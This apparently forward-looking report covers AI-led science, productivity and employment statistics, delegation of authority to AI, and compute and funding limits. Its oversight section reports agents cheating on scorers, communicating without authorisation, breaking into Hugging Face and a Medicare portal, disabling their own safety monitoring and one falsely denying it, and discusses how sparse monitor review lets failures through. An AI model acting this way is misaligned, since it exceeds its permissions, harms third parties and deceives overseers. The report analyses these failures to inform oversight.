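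Anthropic's main result in biology came from searching existing DNA databases. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched them for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Together the agents spent nearly 20,000 hours searching, about as many as one person works in ten years of full-time employment. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, and finding out what an enzyme does normally takes experiments.

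Scientists also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

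Anthropic's answer addresses possible copying, but not whether its biologists guided the agents. Two teams that search the same public databases might well find the same system independently. But if the biologists told the agents what kind of system to look for, the result is better evidence of how fast AI can search than of its scientific judgement. A full record of the instructions would show whether they did.

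### From quick answers to slow ones

In a talk reported in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, Roberta Raileanu, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, says the general problem is that AI researchers know how to search for anything they can measure but don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. People who expect AI to stay confined to mathematics and programming think this problem will last, while those who expect it to beat experts at nearly everything think developers will find ways round it.

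Models can practise research judgement on past experiments by predicting whether an idea worked and checking the answer at once, instead of waiting months for a result. Old drug trials and economic policies could be used in the same way. The protein results also show that a model not built for biology can be useful there through its skills in reasoning and programming.

However, records of past work contain only what people chose to try, so they can't show whether an untried idea would have succeeded. An AI judge that learns from them may also reward work that merely resembles good research. Agents trained to get high scores from such a judge could learn to exploit its mistakes, much as Sol and Fable 5 exploited random variation in their scores.

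Clear measures don't guarantee fast progress either. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries. By August, the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat. There was no dramatic change in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient ways of doing a calculation, even though its results are usually easy to measure. METR cautions that companies may be keeping such discoveries to themselves, since a more efficient training method is more valuable to keep secret than a theorem.

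Epoch's task also had a clear measure, but the better of the two agents achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Each attempt used expensive chip time and gave a noisy result, whereas an attempt at a proof needs only the model's own computing. This suggests that the cost and reliability of feedback matter, as well as whether a score exists. If so, costly and unreliable feedback could slow the automation of AI research, because ideas for frontier models eventually need large, expensive tests. It would be an even greater obstacle in medicine or government, so the mathematical results can give only limited support to the idea of a century of progress in a decade.

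Newer models could overcome this by learning more from each experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the resulting papers are accepted, or if an agent responds to a bad review by starting again with a better experiment, that would be strong evidence that AI's judgement is improving in fields where computers can't check its work.

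## Statistics on jobs, output and business use of AI

AI that struggles to write a good research paper could still take over much ordinary office work. If this were happening on a large scale, employment should be falling in the occupations that are easiest to automate. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that researchers looked for this pattern in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found a mostly stable labour market. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and changes in US employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

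Stable employment doesn't prove that AI has had little effect. AI may speed up single tasks without raising a company's final output, and companies may sell more or stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone. These statistics also mostly measure who does the work, so they are much weaker evidence of who directs it.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The trial's tools are now far out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

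METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

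Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9.5 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across several questions. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though it adds little to the project.

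Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

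### From code to finished software

Company records avoid the problems of self-reporting. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. The company's technology chief ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

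AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and his colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came from things that affected everyone, which could include pressure from management and AI tools that the usage records missed. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

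The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. But the company had a modern, AI-friendly culture and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Code review changed as much as output did. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality held up, though less careful reviewers may also miss more faults. People at this company could still reject code, but they reviewed it less closely.

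More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

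| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, which means that more of one does very little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both matter equally and both start at 1, output at a single stage is

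Y = [½ × (AI output)^(−3) + ½ × (human work)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Doubling AI's output then raises Y by 21%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

That ceiling rises as AI takes over the remaining work, and the company He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its review to AI. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could differ.

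Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

### Call centres

Customer service is one of the most obvious places to look for jobs lost to AI, because chatbots can answer many of the same questions as people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62 readings, and the latest drop was the steepest. Half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

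In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in step with other office jobs. Revelio Labs found that after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while the others kept growing, so a general slump in office work does not explain the decline. Companies may still have cut call centre jobs for other reasons, such as moving customers to ordinary websites and apps.

Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to a report by the industry's own association described in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The two sets of figures are compatible, because a company that closes a call centre in Ohio and opens a smaller one in Manila reduces the global number of jobs but adds jobs in the Philippines. The global figure is therefore the better measure of whether the work needs fewer people.

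*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment growth in outsourcing is also slowing in the Philippines, although revenue is still rising. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The Straits Times argues that this is partly because the old target, which required growth of 9.6% a year, was too ambitious. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also reduce hiring.

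The newspaper also cites research in which AI helped support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every call centre had made that gain while losing 5.3% of its staff, the industry would resolve about 9% more problems (0.947 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09). Growing demand can therefore offset much of the labour that AI saves, until demand grows more slowly than productivity.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

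The best evidence of an effect across many occupations comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% after November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

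Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic.

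Interest rates are another possible cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The rise followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once the researchers accounted for the interest rate, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT appeared.

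This is a strong objection to blaming AI for everything that happened after 2022, but it explains the later data less well. The unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used end in October 2025 and omit many graduates who have never had a job. The gap in the payroll data kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

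Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which advertisements for jobs exposed to AI fell relative to those for other jobs after ChatGPT's launch. The fall was not significantly larger for junior jobs than for senior ones. AI probably explains some of the American gap, but nobody has shown how much.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. If young people in exposed occupations made up 4% of all workers, for example, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 1% of all jobs.

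### National figures

Companies rarely name AI as the reason for dismissals. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count misses jobs that companies never advertised. It may also include cuts that had other causes, because blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales or excessive hiring. The monthly numbers are erratic. A separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

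In the latest Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of American establishments used AI, and another 28.2% expected to within six months. Lichtenberg notes that the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable. The survey counts a café that writes its menus with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims. It also counts workplaces rather than workers. If one office with 250 staff uses AI and nine shops with five staff each do not, only 10% of the establishments use AI, but they employ 85% of the workers.

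In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Daily use could mean anything from using AI for one email to supervising agents for eight hours.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If the 16% who use AI daily had started with average output and become 40% more productive over three years, the lowest median in METR's survey, national productivity would have risen by 6.4%, or about 2.1 points a year. This would leave nothing for other sources of growth, so gains that large probably have not reached national output. With the 15% gain found in the customer service research, AI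 would have added 0.8 points a year, which could easily go unnoticed in the total.

Productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. It can rise when companies install better equipment or low-productivity firms close, and fall when companies keep staff they don't currently need. But some industries show what early displacement might look like. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink.

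US workers' share of national income has reached a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different definition.

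Labour's share falls whenever productivity grows faster than hourly pay, whatever the cause. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr pointed out in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Most of the decline may therefore have nothing to do with generative AI. The record low is still compatible with early automation, because workers' share falls sharply while wages are still rising in the worked example based on Korinek and Suh's model.

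### Slow adoption or late statistics

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption takes decades, which is one explanation for these modest figures. It fits the small rise in software releases well, since companies seem to need new ways of working before they can benefit from more code. It fits less well with how quickly AI took over the coding. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year.

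The opposing explanation is that national statistics lag, and would look much like this shortly before a rapid change. Employers may be waiting for a reason to cut jobs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically held off on layoffs due to automation until recessions. Goldman expects companies to continue hiring and firing few people for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

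Rapid growth from a small base is also easy to miss. Suppose AI did 1% of all work in 2026 and the people it freed found equally productive work. The table shows how much AI would add to productivity growth if its share of all work doubled or quadrupled each year.

| Year | AI's share, doubling | Added productivity growth | AI's share, quadrupling | Added productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
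| 2027 | 2% | 1.0% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 2028 | 4% | 2.1% | 16% | 14% |
| 2029 | 8% | 4.3% | 64% | 133% |

In both cases the statistics for 2026 would look ordinary. But ordinary statistics are somewhat more likely if no rapid change is coming, so they are slight evidence against one. For example, if statistics this ordinary had a 90% chance under slow adoption and a 60% chance shortly before a rapid change, someone who began with even odds should now put slow adoption at 60%.

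The 2027 data should be more informative. The thresholds below are rough and are based on AI's share of the work either growing slowly or roughly quadrupling.

| Measure | Late 2026 or latest figure | If adoption is slow | If rapid change is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual productivity growth | 2.1% | stays between 1% and 3% | about 5% for several quarters |
| Software releases after adopting AI | 1.3 times | rise slowly, well behind code | start to catch up with code |
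| Employment gap for young workers | 19% | levels off or widens slowly | widens faster and reaches experienced workers |
| Global call centre employment | 5.3% below peak | falls by a few per cent a year | falls by 10% or more, including in the Philippines |

The gap between code and releases should be one of the earliest signals, because software developers adopted AI first and the stages still done by people are easy to identify. The young workers' gap will be the easiest to follow, because *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) announces a public dashboard that will update it every month. Adoption rates will be less useful, since more companies will use AI under either explanation.

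If statistics in 2027 showed no unusual change, it would be less plausible that people will stop directing the economy by the end of the decade, because the whole change would have to happen in about three years. An acceleration could still be under way within AI companies, which employ too few people to affect national totals.

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. A recession would make such figures harder to interpret, because companies lay people off in a downturn whether or not they have AI to replace them. The recovery would be more revealing. If sales returned to their old level and companies did not rehire for the jobs most exposed to AI but hired normally for others, AI would be the likely reason.

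## Decisions delegated to AI and cases of lost oversight

Employment figures measure who does the work, but the human-led era also depends on who has authority over that work. A minister who signs a regulation has authority over it even if a civil servant drafted every word. But that authority means little if the minister can't tell whether the draft is good, or can't withdraw the regulation once it causes harm.

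Three questions help show who holds authority over AI's work: who sets the goal, who can check the result, and who can stop the process. In late 2026 people still set most of the goals. They were much less able to check the results, and they could stop an AI system only after noticing that something was wrong, which sometimes took weeks.

### AI research inside companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents inside AI companies. Handoff covers doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. It is complete once agents develop their own successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work. The companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

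People still make most of the decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, but a person chose the direction. Senior staff decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. According to the body of the Apollo report, people control the major decisions. The report's summary suggests that companies are increasingly handing over even these, on the grounds that Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, but people supervise that work and approve its results.

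Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million.

Reviewing only a small share of flags need not be a problem if AI filters pass the worst cases to people. Suppose 70 of the week's 100,000 flags are truly dangerous. If people read 50 flags a week at random, they will find a dangerous one about every seven months. If the filter ranks the dangerous ones first, all 50 will be dangerous. Human oversight therefore depends on the quality of the filter, which Anthropic has not tested extensively. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in agents' work to see how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security similarly adds fictitious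 weapons to screeners' X-ray images.

Even when a monitor works, people may act slowly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Companies also have a strong reason to reduce human review. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so removing the wait would make a session five times faster. The company would gain less than that, because an engineer can work on one session while another waits. Still, a company that fears losing its lead will be tempted to let another AI system approve the work.

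Requiring a human signature may not prevent this shift. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

### Personal agents and military targeting

Personal agents hold less authority, but many more people use them. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

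Users decide which accounts to connect and can disconnect them later, though this doesn't take back emails already sent. Dots can also act on their own initiative, so users don't set every goal. It is easy to check one purchase, but reading every message would use up much of the time the agent saves. The stakes are usually low, and most users could easily manage without the agent. They would give up more control if they stopped checking what agents bought, because the agents' choices would help decide which companies succeed.

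Military targeting has much higher stakes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

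If so, a person can stop a strike before launch, but may not have time to check the target properly unless enough people share the work. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer working without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each target. A hundred officers sharing the work around the clock would have almost two and a half hours for each.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the target against the same records could have approved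 it in good faith.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained some private data. OpenAI had told them to pass the test, but nobody had told them to break into another company.

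OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four causes of the incident: agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and tended to adopt other agents' goals. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but did so when another agent told it to. Some agents refused to take part.

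*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They already had a way to get the answers by cheating but feared that the scorer would reject those answers. This fear was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the answer. The agents tried to hide evidence of cheating, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Wanting to get past the scorer is a narrower and less alarming motive than wanting to escape human control, but it still led to a serious break-in.

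OpenAI missed chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but they restarted the tests and by 8 July agents had built another. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

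In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, so for about three months it could not check what the agent had done or decide how to respond. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

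In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but the company had no satisfying explanation.

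### Slipping control or faults that people can fix

OpenAI's account gives good reasons to think the July break-in resulted from correctable mistakes. The company monitored most of its internal coding agents but had not turned those monitors on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, adding the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made agents up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

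OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models can use tools. It is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are practical remedies for known causes, but OpenAI estimated the benefit of monitoring after it had studied the incident and improved its methods, so the same monitors may work less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

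Other evidence suggests that the problem is growing as AI becomes more capable. Weaker agents could not have found so many unknown security flaws or organised an attack by hundreds of agents. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible. Pistillo and colleagues list incidents involving all the leading AI companies, so the problem is not just one company's carelessness. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. The October cases are especially worrying because monitoring is one of OpenAI's main remedies.

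A count of incidents can't show which reading is right, because companies now run far more agents and publish more about their failures. If agents did ten times as much work while their rate of serious failure halved, there would be five times as many serious failures. At Anthropic's volume of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, one serious failure per ten million transcripts would mean five to ten every week.

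The two readings are partly compatible. People found and corrected specific faults, but more capable agents could do more damage before anyone noticed. The agents gained access to computers but not authority over OpenAI or Hugging Face, and people eventually shut them out. The incidents are therefore evidence that oversight is unreliable, but not that AI has begun to run these organisations.

A similar failure would be more serious if agents were training their own successors. Chan and colleagues warn that faulty systems could corrupt the next generation while people lost the expertise needed to notice. They add that AI could speed up safety research, which might keep oversight from falling behind.

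Independent investigators could test whether OpenAI's remedies work. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered only one week of activity and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. METR wants broader investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

### Handing over control on purpose

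People might also give up control deliberately. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

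The report cited Amodei's past remarks. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he added that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if that led to worse decisions.

In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view was "mixed". He also said that AI's freedom to build the next AI systems may need limits.

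Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same words as Amodei, calling a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Altman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

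Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or of AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, a promise to keep people in charge is unlikely to be kept without limits on what companies build.

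All three men therefore reject rule by AI, at least in public. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Their companies have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of a handover is adding to a public backlash. The three men's statements are weaker evidence of what will happen than the decisions they delegate to AI.

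Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also hard to maintain. Assigning hospital beds is a task if officials decide which patients get priority and can check that the AI follows those priorities. If they let the AI set the priorities because its choices save more lives, it has begun to govern the hospital. If officials handed over enough decisions this way, the result would be gradual disempowerment, even if nobody had voted for AI to govern.

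Some people in the industry expect this outcome without wanting it. In a Harvard lecture, OpenAI's Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society, which people accept because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. People who build AI have less reason to try to prevent a handover if they believe nobody can.

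A voluntary transfer of authority to AI would also end the human-led era, even if everyone had agreed to it and AI governed well. At first people could vote to take their authority back, but after a generation without practice at governing, they might not know how to use it.

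## Money, chips, power and politics as limits on further progress

People can hand authority only to AI that is good enough to use it, and developers have improved AI partly by buying far more computing power every year. Continued progress therefore requires that companies can pay for and obtain enough chips and electricity, and that they and their governments are willing to go on.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their later plans for 2026, reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), total as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That is about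 80% more than in 2025. If spending kept growing at that rate, the four companies would spend nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year.

The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle have already committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

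They and their rivals are borrowing to cover the costs. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The Bank also warned that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

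A company that sells bonds to pay for data centres has to keep persuading lenders, so a bad year threatens its plans more than those of a company that pays out of profits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars. It calculates that AI companies' revenue would also exceed hundreds of billions before then if it kept tripling every year. It lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth might stop sooner.

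### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Part of the growth comes from more powerful chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled.

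AI chips need fast memory, which manufacturers attach in a difficult step called packaging, and both memory and packaging capacity are scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites the research firm IDC, which found that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and phone shipments to fall about 14%.

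So far, AI companies have got much of their extra memory by outbidding phone and computer makers. They can't do that for long, because once they buy half of the world's memory, their share can only double once more. After that, growth depends on new factories or on designs that need less memory.

The shortage already affects AI companies' customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had strained the company's capacity. Chips can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so a popular product can slow research as well as fund it.

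A shortage of skilled workers is a more distant limit. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that the shortage will probably keep the world's cumulative AI computing below 10^36 operations by 2034. That ceiling is about five million times the largest training run that The Decoder, summarizing an earlier Epoch AI study, reported as feasible by 2030. It would rule out only routes to advanced AI that need an extraordinary amount of computing.

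### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Bain's *Technology Report* projects higher demand, up to 200 gigawatts for computing by 2030. Constant demand at that level would total about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year. Half of that demand could be in the United States, where total electricity use has been fairly flat for 20 years.

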